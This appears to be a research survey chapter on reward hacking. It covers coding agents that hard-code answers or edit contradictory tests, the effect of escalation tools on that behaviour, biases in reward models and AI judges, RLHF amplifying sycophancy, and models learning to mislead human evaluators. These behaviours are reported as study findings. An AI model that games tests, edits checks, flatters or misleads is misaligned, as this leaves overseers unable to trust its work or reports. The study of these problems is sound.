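In most of the experiments so far, the policy could find a mistake in the answer key only by trial and error. A coding agent, a language model that can read files and write and run programs, can often read the key directly, because developers let it see some of the tests its program has to pass. If those tests conflict with the written task, a program that follows the instructions fails, and the agent can see which output would have passed.

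Sometimes the tests contradict the task, for example by expecting a zero where the task asks for positive integers. Other tests accept only one output when the task allows many. One contest problem gives a number N and asks for any positive integers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 1, any A works if M is 1, but the test accepts only A = 20250126, which looks like a date and can't be derived from the problem.

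Tests that contradict the instructions fail correct programs, unlike leaky tests, which pass wrong ones. But an agent that can read the contradictory tests can still earn reward by hard-coding, which means writing the expected outputs into the program instead of computing them.

### How often agents hard-code the answers

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each problem came in a folder with a testing script and most of its test cases. The agent had ten minutes per problem and could read and edit everything in the folder. Nine of the problems were ambiguous in one of the ways described above.

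| Agent (model) | Hard-coded on unambiguous problems | Hard-coded on ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 of 145 (0.7%) | 4 of 9 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 of 145 (2.1%) | 3 of 9 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 of 145 (0%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only nine ambiguous problems. If ambiguity made no difference, the probability of at least four of Codex's five hard-coded solutions falling on those nine problems would be about 1 in 37,000. The corresponding probabilities are about 1 in 390 for Claude Code and 1 in 330 for Gemini CLI. The size of the effect is much less certain. Four out of nine is compatible with a true rate from 14 to 79 percent, and only one problem separates each agent from the next in the ranking.

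How the researchers found the ambiguous problems may also have widened the gap. GPT-5 identified seven in advance, and the researchers added two more while reviewing the agents' work. They reviewed mainly runs that their detectors had flagged, so they were more likely to recognize a problem as ambiguous if an agent had hacked it.

Results for later models vary widely. Gabor and colleagues ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the same setup and found no significant overall trend with release date, although Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less than its older ones. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) ran 14 newer models five times on each of the nine ambiguous problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 55.6 percent of runs and Grok 4.5 in 37.8 percent, while Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did. The median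 across the 14 models was 10 percent. On nine unambiguous problems, hacking was close to zero.

The nine problems also differ greatly in how often they were hacked. Across the eight models that Gomez studied in detail, 31 of 40 runs hacked the problem with the arbitrary number. Only one of 40 hacked a problem whose single faulty test case was hidden from the agent, so the agent had nothing to copy.

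### What counts as hacking here?

Gabor and colleagues found that it was unclear what counted as reward hacking on many ambiguous problems. For example, an agent that returns 20250126 for N = 1 has given a valid answer, even though it copied it from the test. An agent might also rewrite the test to accept every valid output, which the researchers say could reasonably count as benign or even desirable. They did not classify one program as hacking when it computed the right number and then looked up how many decimal places the test required. They did classify a program as hacking when it had special logic for producing an output that the problem statement rules out.

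The definition of hacking affects the measured rate. Gomez counted every edit to the test files as hacking, regardless of what the agent then submitted. With no intervention, the eight models hacked in 85 of 360 runs, or 23.6 percent. In 30 of those 85 runs, the agent edited the tests but submitted a program that independent checks found correct. Not counting these 30 runs as hacking lowers the rate to 15.3 percent.

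*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this uncertainty by creating the conflicts deliberately. A language model altered the tests of existing coding tasks in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected output with a wrong one, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5 to pass. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a second that demands a different output for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test is flawed, so an agent whose program passes the tests has broken the instructions.

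The benchmark draws on LiveCodeBench and on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. *EPISTEME* (2026) reports that the LiveCodeBench part has 103 tasks of each kind. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the original repair nor an unchanged program could pass the altered tests. They discarded the changes that failed this check, which were 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tasks.

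In 2025, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9 percent). The most recent scores, from November 2026, cover only LiveCodeBench. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports cheating rates of 21.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. All the cheating was on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43 percent. A single special case can't satisfy two tests that contradict each other, and no model passed a conflicting task.

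GPT-5 hacked 44 percent of EvilGenie's ambiguous problems and Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 33 percent, compared with about 0 and 5 percent on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench in a comparable setup. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an answer that is valid but different from their own than one that is wrong. If so, ambiguous problems may lead to more hard-coding than incorrect tests do. ImpossibleBench's strict instructions could also explain part of the difference.

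### Is it ambiguity or difficulty?

An agent can't honestly pass tests that contradict its instructions, which makes the task as hard as possible. Agents might hack such tasks simply because they hack whatever they can't solve. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this explanation. In its experiments, five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, which were set by changes such as allowing fewer guesses or adding disks. Each game included a hidden solution file and a bug that the model could exploit. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

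So difficulty can drive hacking even when everyone agrees on what it means to win. But the games did not vary ambiguity, and they were not coding tasks. Three other results suggest that difficulty does not fully explain hacking in coding tasks.

First, the EvilGenie agents rarely hard-coded when they failed on unambiguous problems. They failed to produce a legitimate, correct solution 171 times on those problems and hard-coded in four of those cases, compared with nine of 22 on the ambiguous problems. Difficulty seems to have encouraged a milder shortcut, writing programs that handle many test cases without solving the problem in general. Claude Code submitted 30 of these on the unambiguous problems. If all such programs are counted along with hard-coding, the agents took shortcuts in 35 of the 171 cases and 12 of the 22.

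Second, agents cheat even on very easy tasks. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small exercises, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. The other five models cheated in 65 to 100 percent of their runs. Any of these models can write a palindrome checker, so only the contradiction made the reward hard to earn.

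Third, agents often cheat before they have struggled. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs that Ghosh examined, the agent wrote the special case into the first version of the program, before running any tests. The number of consecutive failed test runs did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that did not.

None of these studies varies difficulty and ambiguity separately. An experiment could do so by giving agents the same easy and hard problems under two conditions, one with a complete set of tests and the other with a set that accepts only one of the valid outputs.

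Hacking rates also depend heavily on the setup. Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro never hacked EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, but cheated on 69 and 65 percent of the small exercises. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on the exercises, but cheated on 43 percent of the one-off tasks. Qwen and DeepSeek may have cheated more on the exercises because doing so takes one extra line, while cheating on a contest problem may require storing many outputs, but that would not explain Sonnet's results.

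### Stating which instruction comes first

Ozer and Nti told the agents to implement each function according to its specification, and also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They did not say which mattered more. In 454 of 467 cheating runs, two AI judges agreed that the agent's reasoning recognized the conflict between the tests and the specification. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of them, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120 cheating runs.

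The researchers then added two sentences of guidance. In the first, they told the agent that the specification takes priority and that it should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. In the second, they told it that reporting a conflict was acceptable. With this guidance, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The five models that had cheated without the guidance had done so in 88 percent of the matching runs.

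The effect is very large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of clarity. The added guidance sets a priority, forbids the hack and permits an honest failure, and any of the three might account for much of the change. The researchers also added this condition after seeing their main results. Still, the result suggests that much of the original cheating came from how the models resolved an ambiguous instruction, since the same models followed the specification once the guidance gave it priority.

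Other wordings have helped less consistently. Ghosh told Claude Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests, and cheating fell from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. Zhong and colleagues found that stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92 to 1 percent, but o3 still cheated on 33 percent. An explicit ban reduced hacking in the games but did not end it.

A rule that the specification takes priority may also be less useful when the tests accept only one of several valid outputs. A program that returns 20250126 for N = 1 satisfies both the specification and the test, so the agent can follow the rule and still copy the answer.

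### Giving agents somewhere to report the problem

Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Gomez used EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems to test a tool that let agents send a structured report to a human reviewer. Some agents got the tool, some got a written policy that defined and prohibited reward hacking, some got both, and some got neither. A fifth group got only a short instruction in the prompt not to hack. Each of the eight models ran every problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition. The right-hand column, calculated from Gomez's counts, excludes runs where the agent edited the tests but submitted a correct program.

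| What the agent received | Hacking rate | Rate without edits that came with a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Policy and tool | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The combination worked best on both measures and barely changed how many problems agents solved. On the stricter measure, though, the policy alone did nearly as well. Much of the tool's added benefit came from reducing test edits by agents whose programs were correct anyway.

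Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them named the actual defect. Agents without a reporting tool usually did not report the problem. Across all conditions, agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44 percent of runs, but did so in their submitted answers in only 12 percent.

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still hacked in 24.4 percent of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 17.8 percent. The prompts that introduced the tool also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the encouragement to use it. Gomez picked the models partly because they had hacked in the same baseline runs used for comparison, which could slightly exaggerate the improvement. Nine problems are also a weak basis for generalizing.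 In the main analysis, the policy and tool together cut the odds of hacking by a factor of 9.2. In another analysis, which allowed for similarities between runs on the same problem, the factor was 5.6, with a 95 percent interval from 2.1 to 14.6.

The wording of the instructions can also determine whether an honest agent reports a defect or merely stops. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three recent models seven repair tasks from ImpossibleBench whose tests contradict the instructions. With no added social pressure, none edited a protected test in 46 runs, though the study did not count programs tailored to fit the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in all 13 runs whose instructions detailed what was off limits, but in none of the seven that used the benchmark's own wording.

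### What finished models can't reveal about training

All of these experiments tested finished models, so they don't show how the models learned their behavior. *ImpossibleBench* leaves open whether the tendency to cheat comes from pretraining, from later training or from exposure to environments that rewarded hacking.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach a policy to copy expected outputs from tests. If the policy trains on the problem with the arbitrary number, programs that follow the instructions get no reward. A rare program that copies the expected output gets full reward, and GRPO reinforces it strongly because it is rare. Copying works on any task where the agent can read the tests, so training on a few ambiguous ones might teach a habit that carries over to many other tasks.

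The closest evidence comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), which trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, but only slightly on the SWE-bench part. This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit contradictory tests, but not that ambiguous tests teach this, because the researchers chose environments that were easy to hack and did not compare ambiguous tasks with clear ones. A direct test would train one copy of a model on tasks with ambiguous tests, another on the same tasks with corrected tests, and perhaps a third with reward for reporting the defect, then compare how often each cheats on new problems.

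## Reward models trained on divided preferences

A coding agent can often read the tests that will score its work, but a request for advice or a recipe has no tests. RLHF therefore relies on a reward model, which is trained on annotated pairs of responses and then scores responses that no annotator has seen. While a wrong answer in an answer key mostly affects one question, a reward model can learn a general rule from how annotators split on a few thousand pairs, and that rule then affects the reward on every prompt.

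### From votes to reward gaps

The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r_A − r_B is the gap between their rewards

Only the gap d matters, as Liu and colleagues note, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing. If a share s of the annotators choose A, training on all their votes minimizes

loss = −s ln P − (1 − s) ln(1 − P)

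The loss is lowest when P = s, so d = ln(s / (1 − s)). For the 6 to 4 item, this gives ln 1.5, the gap of 0.41 found earlier. At that gap, the six votes for A increase d as strongly as the four votes for B decrease it. If the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, there are no votes for B to offset those for A, and the gap grows until training ends or other pairs limit it.

A policy can reproduce the split from a gap of 0.41. With a drift penalty of strength β, a policy that starts with equal probabilities for A and B ends with odds of e^(d/β) in favor of A, where d is the gap. If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the policy answers A 60 percent of the time. The same β would reproduce a 9 to 1 split or a 51 to 49 split, which no single penalty could do when the reward was the share of votes. Weaker penalties exaggerate the split, though. With β = 0.1, the odds on the 6 to 4 item are 1.5¹⁰,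 or about 58 to 1, and the policy answers A 98 percent of the time.

Reward models also generalize from one pair to another. In the earlier example, 60 percent of annotators prefer the longer response in each pair. A reward model that can learn only a general bonus for the longer response would set that bonus as follows.

| Label on each pair | Longer response wins | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|
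| One annotator's choice | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of 5 annotators | 68% | 0.77 |
| Majority of 25 annotators | 85% | 1.7 |

A single annotator's label can't show how divided annotators are on a pair of responses, but over many similar pairs such labels average out to the right reward gap. Majority voting makes the gap too large, and adding annotators to each vote widens it further.

### Do reward models notice when people disagree?

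Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority labels or every annotator's vote. They converted the reward gap on each held-out pair into the probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher, and the table shows the averages. Annotators "agreed" if none of them preferred the response that the majority rejected, though some may have called the pair a tie. They "disagreed strongly" if each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

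| Annotators | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Disagreed strongly | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, so neither response in a divided pair can get more than 75 percent of the votes, but the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 80 percent on these pairs. Training on all votes lowered this to 66 percent, a plausible level for divided pairs, but lowered confidence on agreed pairs just as much. The extra votes corrected the model's overall confidence but did not help it distinguish divided pairs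 from agreed ones.

A small gap can mean either that annotators saw no difference between two responses or that they disagreed about which was better. The reward models were less confident on ties, so their confidence partly reflected whether two responses were about equally good. They may have scored pairs that divided annotators as clear wins because the responses differed noticeably, often in length or format.

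Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify contested pairs. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the ordinary Bradley-Terry models would have picked out the contested one only 44 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. An AI judge did little better. It named a winner, instead of a tie, on 73 percent of the agreed MultiPref pairs and 74 percent of the contested ones. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner somewhat less often for contested pairs (57 percent) than for agreed ones (65 percent). A 3 to 1 vote counts as contested and a vote with some ties can count as agreed, so the two groups don't correspond exactly to bare majorities and unanimous votes.

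A smaller experiment points the same way. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had three people estimate how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs of responses. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 on prompts with several. The researchers then retrained the model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when ten simulated votes from a language model agreed, which raised the lower correlation to 0.63. But each contested pair still has a single recorded winner, and nothing in the loss for that pair stops its gap from growing.

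*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed or rated two responses as similar in quality. Some of that drop is expected, since correlations tend to fall when there is less real difference to predict.

### How a third answer can change the winner

Even a reward model that learned perfectly from every vote would have to merge the annotators' preferences into one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the choices depend on "hidden context", which is information the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator is. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over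 all the other responses.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. If each pair appears equally often in the training data, the best-fitting rewards put B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C. With only A and B in the data, A would lead by 0.41, so adding C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order of A and B. The fitted rewards also imply that 42 percent of annotators prefer A to B, when 60 percent do, because three rewards can't reproduce all three pairwise votes.

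The result depends on which pairs the developer collects. In this example, A regains the lead if more than half of all comparisons are between A and B. Since the responses usually come from a language model, the mix of good and bad drafts it happens to write can determine which response the policy learns to give.

A developer looking for a compromise might choose B deliberately, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40 percent of annotators rank A last. But here the choice of pairs determined the winner without anyone deciding that a compromise was the goal. Annotators could also manipulate the outcome. If the 60 percent falsely reported that they preferred C to B, the Borda counts would be 60 percent for A, 40 for B and 50 for C, and A would win.

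Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on all the applicants' choices would give lower scores to responses that mention the grant, even if the benefit to poorer students far outweighed the inconvenience to the rest. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, but that this problem doesn't arise when the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every response. Independent mistakes by annotators are therefore much less of a concern than groups of annotators who consistently favor particular responses.

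Something similar can happen with a single annotator who never makes a mistake. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider a model that can't tell all questions apart and so has to use the same strategy on many of them. The questions then act like voters with different favorite strategies. A strategy that has the highest total value but is never the best on any one question can lose the Borda count. They prove that any method that learns only from comparisons will, in some cases, fall short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

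### Two sets of instructions in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no label showing which instruction applied. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

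| Training data | Scores the harmful response higher | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. A policy trained on its rewards would be rewarded for complying with those prompts. The researchers did not train such a policy, and the figures describe reward models and jailbreaks from 2023. The annotators in this dataset also differed because they had different instructions, which divided them much more sharply than most differences in taste would.

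### Predicting a range of rewards

To make hidden context visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60 percent vote for A requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.25. A difference of 0.25 between the means with a combined spread of 1 would fit, and so would a difference of 1 with a combined spread of 4. One pair can't show which is right, so the model has to learn the spread from how each response fares against many others. A second, "categorical" version gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels.

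To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²)

An r² near 1 means that the text of the responses accounts for almost all the variation in reward. The version with means and standard deviations gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The combined data had the lowest r² in both versions, as it should, but the values differ so much between versions that r² is meaningful only for comparing datasets under the same version.

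The predicted range also allows a cautious reward, which ranks responses by a low percentile of their predicted reward instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful response has the higher mean, but the cautious reward ranks the refusal higher because its first percentile is 0.03, compared with −1.33 for the harmful response.

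With the categorical version, this caution cut the share of jailbreaks on which the model preferred the harmful response from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, and the model judged helpfulness as well as before. With the other version, the share fell from 30.5 to 20.3 percent. Without the caution, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, which preferred the harmful response on 25.1 percent of jailbreaks, so the drop from 25.1 to 13.4 percent is the fairest measure of the gain. The same rule might be less desirable on questions of taste, where it could favor a bland response that nobody dislikes over responses that people feel strongly about.

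Later tests on ordinary disagreement were less encouraging. When Zhang and colleagues trained the version with means and standard deviations on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones 55 and 57 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). It predicted annotators' choices correctly only 53 and 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 and 68 percent for ordinary reward models trained on majority labels. Their own version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly people preferred a response, restored the accuracy and raised detection of contested pairs to 62 and 58 percent. A classifier trained on HelpSteer2's individual ratings reached 65 percent. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text, but not reliably enough to catch most contested pairs.

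In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) learn a set of reward functions, each meant to satisfy a different group of compatible preferences. On the same jailbreak test, their method ranked the harmful response higher 17.6 percent of the time using the average reward, and 15.0 percent using the tenth percentile. Only the cautious categorical version of the earlier method did better, at 13.4 percent. Their main criticism of the earlier method is that a separate range for each response does not record whether the same people dislike several of them. They accept that this matters little for scoring single chatbot responses, and more for tasks with many steps, where one group could lose out at every step.

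### What decides the reward on a close pair?

When two responses are about equally good, a small bias can decide which one annotators prefer, even if the bias is no stronger there than on other pairs. Suppose annotators' preference for length adds 0.41 to the reward gap on every pair, in favor of the longer response. If the longer response is also much better, with a gap of 3 from quality alone, the bias raises its chance of winning from 95 to 97 percent. If the two are equally good, the bias raises that chance from 50 to 60 percent, and majority voting raises it further.

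People are also less consistent when they see little difference between two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days. They preferred the same response in 73.9 percent of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so 50 percent isn't the right chance baseline for the lower figure.

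Evidence on whether longer responses are preferred is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that the responses annotators choose tend to be longer than those they reject. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that people tended to choose the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, but neither tendency was strong. *PIKA* (2025) concludes that length was not the dominant factor because a reward model choosing among five responses picked the longest 30.8 percent of the time, though that is about one and a half times the 20 percent expected by chance. None of these figures separates pairs where the preference was close from pairs where it was clear.

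*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people with AI judges on responses altered to include features such as flattery, vagueness or jargon. People preferred the flattering responses about half the time, while the judges preferred them about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Reward models also favored vague and jargon-filled responses more than people did. This suggests that a model can have a firm preference where people as a whole have none. But people could also average 50 percent by agreeing on every pair, with the flattering response preferred in half the pairs and the other response in the rest, so the average doesn't prove that individual pairs were contested.

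Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, the AI judge preferred compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent. On a separate set of ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. Training a policy on these scores would encourage it to always answer, although refusing or asking for clarification can be just as legitimate.

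Correcting one bias may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one feature from the reward redirects the policy toward other features that correlate with quality. It cites an experiment in which two ways of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators actually preferred the longer response.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) claims more broadly that averaging inconsistent preferences creates false patterns, which policies learn to exploit. This position paper has no experiment to support the claim, but the length example shows one way it could happen, provided that many contested pairs lean in the same direction.

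### How a slight tilt toward agreement grows

Agreement with the user is the surface feature with the most developed theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that do this. When the drift penalty β is strong, training changes that share by about

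p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

If a policy always or never agrees with a false belief, the reward has no variation to amplify. If it agrees only sometimes, even a small difference in reward can matter. Suppose the policy agrees 30 percent of the time, and agreeing always earns 0.41 more than correcting, which is the gap produced by a 6 to 4 vote for agreeing. The exact formula gives 39 percent agreement after training with β = 1, and 96 percent with β = 0.1.

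Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, the reward favors agreement exactly when the average of ln(s / (1 − s)) over these comparisons is positive, where s is the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing response. A few lopsided comparisons can therefore outweigh many close ones. If 55 percent of annotators prefer the agreeing response in nine comparisons and 2 percent do in a tenth, the average is −0.21, so the reward favors correction.

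Majority voting would discard that decisive vote's extra weight. The agreeing response would win nine of the ten comparisons, and a reward model that could learn only one general bonus for agreement would set it at ln 9, or about 2.2. If the same model were trained on all the votes, it would set the bonus very close to zero. The theory thus suggests how close votes could become an exploitable reward for flattery, though Shapira and colleagues did not test majority voting.

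The researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several responses from a policy and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on those where correction did. The policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

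This is good evidence that a tilt in the reward predicts which way the policy will move. It doesn't show that divided annotators caused the tilt, because the experiments did not examine the votes used to train the reward models. Annotators might like supportive responses even when they know the user is wrong, or they might share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second problem is worst when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses.

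### Divided annotators and fooled annotators

Disagreement among annotators is visible in their individual votes until someone aggregates them. But when a response misleads all the annotators in the same way, their votes look like those for a good response. The reward gap is then large, r² does not reveal the problem, and a cautious reward has no disagreement to penalize.

A successful exploit could even make disagreement disappear. For example, a wrong answer with a weak argument might persuade four of ten annotators. As the policy learns to argue better, it persuades seven, then all ten. If the developer collects new votes at each stage, the item looks contested at first, then contested with a majority for the wrong answer, and finally settled. The best-fitting reward for the wrong answer minus that for the right one moves from −0.41 to +0.85 and then grows without limit.

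Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an effect of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared a model before and after RLHF by giving people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge each program. In one experiment, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. After RLHF, people approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely changed. They accepted 70.2 percent of its wrong answers, up from 46.7 percent. For programs, the share of wrong ones accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The evaluators described made-up evidence, consistent arguments for wrong answers, and code that was hard to read but passed the few tests they wrote.

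These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The study may still show that such responses can fool people, but it can't show that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to write them. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general argument that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

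The two problems also call for different remedies. If annotators are divided over taste, the developer can keep all the votes and decide how to weigh them. If annotators are fooled, the developer needs better judgments, for example from people with more time or expertise. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' passages came from readers with no time limit. Another hundred people with three minutes each would mostly have repeated the same mistakes, making the wrong answers look more certain.

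## Rubrics and AI judges, and what their disagreement reveals

Careful human judgments are slow and expensive, so many developers have AI judges score responses instead. For open-ended requests, they often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria to check one at a time. Because AI judges are faster and less expensive, a developer can have several of them score every response during training and see where they disagree. If a policy can game the reward mainly on the responses where judges disagree, that disagreement would be a useful warning sign.

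### How a rubric becomes a reward

The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is

R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

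where every weight counts as a positive number. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for listing three warning signs, 3 for advising the reader to see a doctor, and −2 for making a false claim. A response that lists the signs and makes no false claim, but leaves out the advice, earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. A response that lists the signs, adds the advice and makes a false claim earns 0.8, so GRPO would favor it.

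Whoever writes a rubric settles disagreements between annotators in advance by choosing the criteria and weights. If six in ten readers want a thorough answer and four want a brief one, a rubric with nine criteria about content and one about brevity favors thorough answers. People may also disagree about a single criterion, such as whether a response "explains the risks" if it only implies them.

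### Training against a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with automatically generated rubrics. They trained it on each subject twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

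Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Subject | Judge during training | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
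|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

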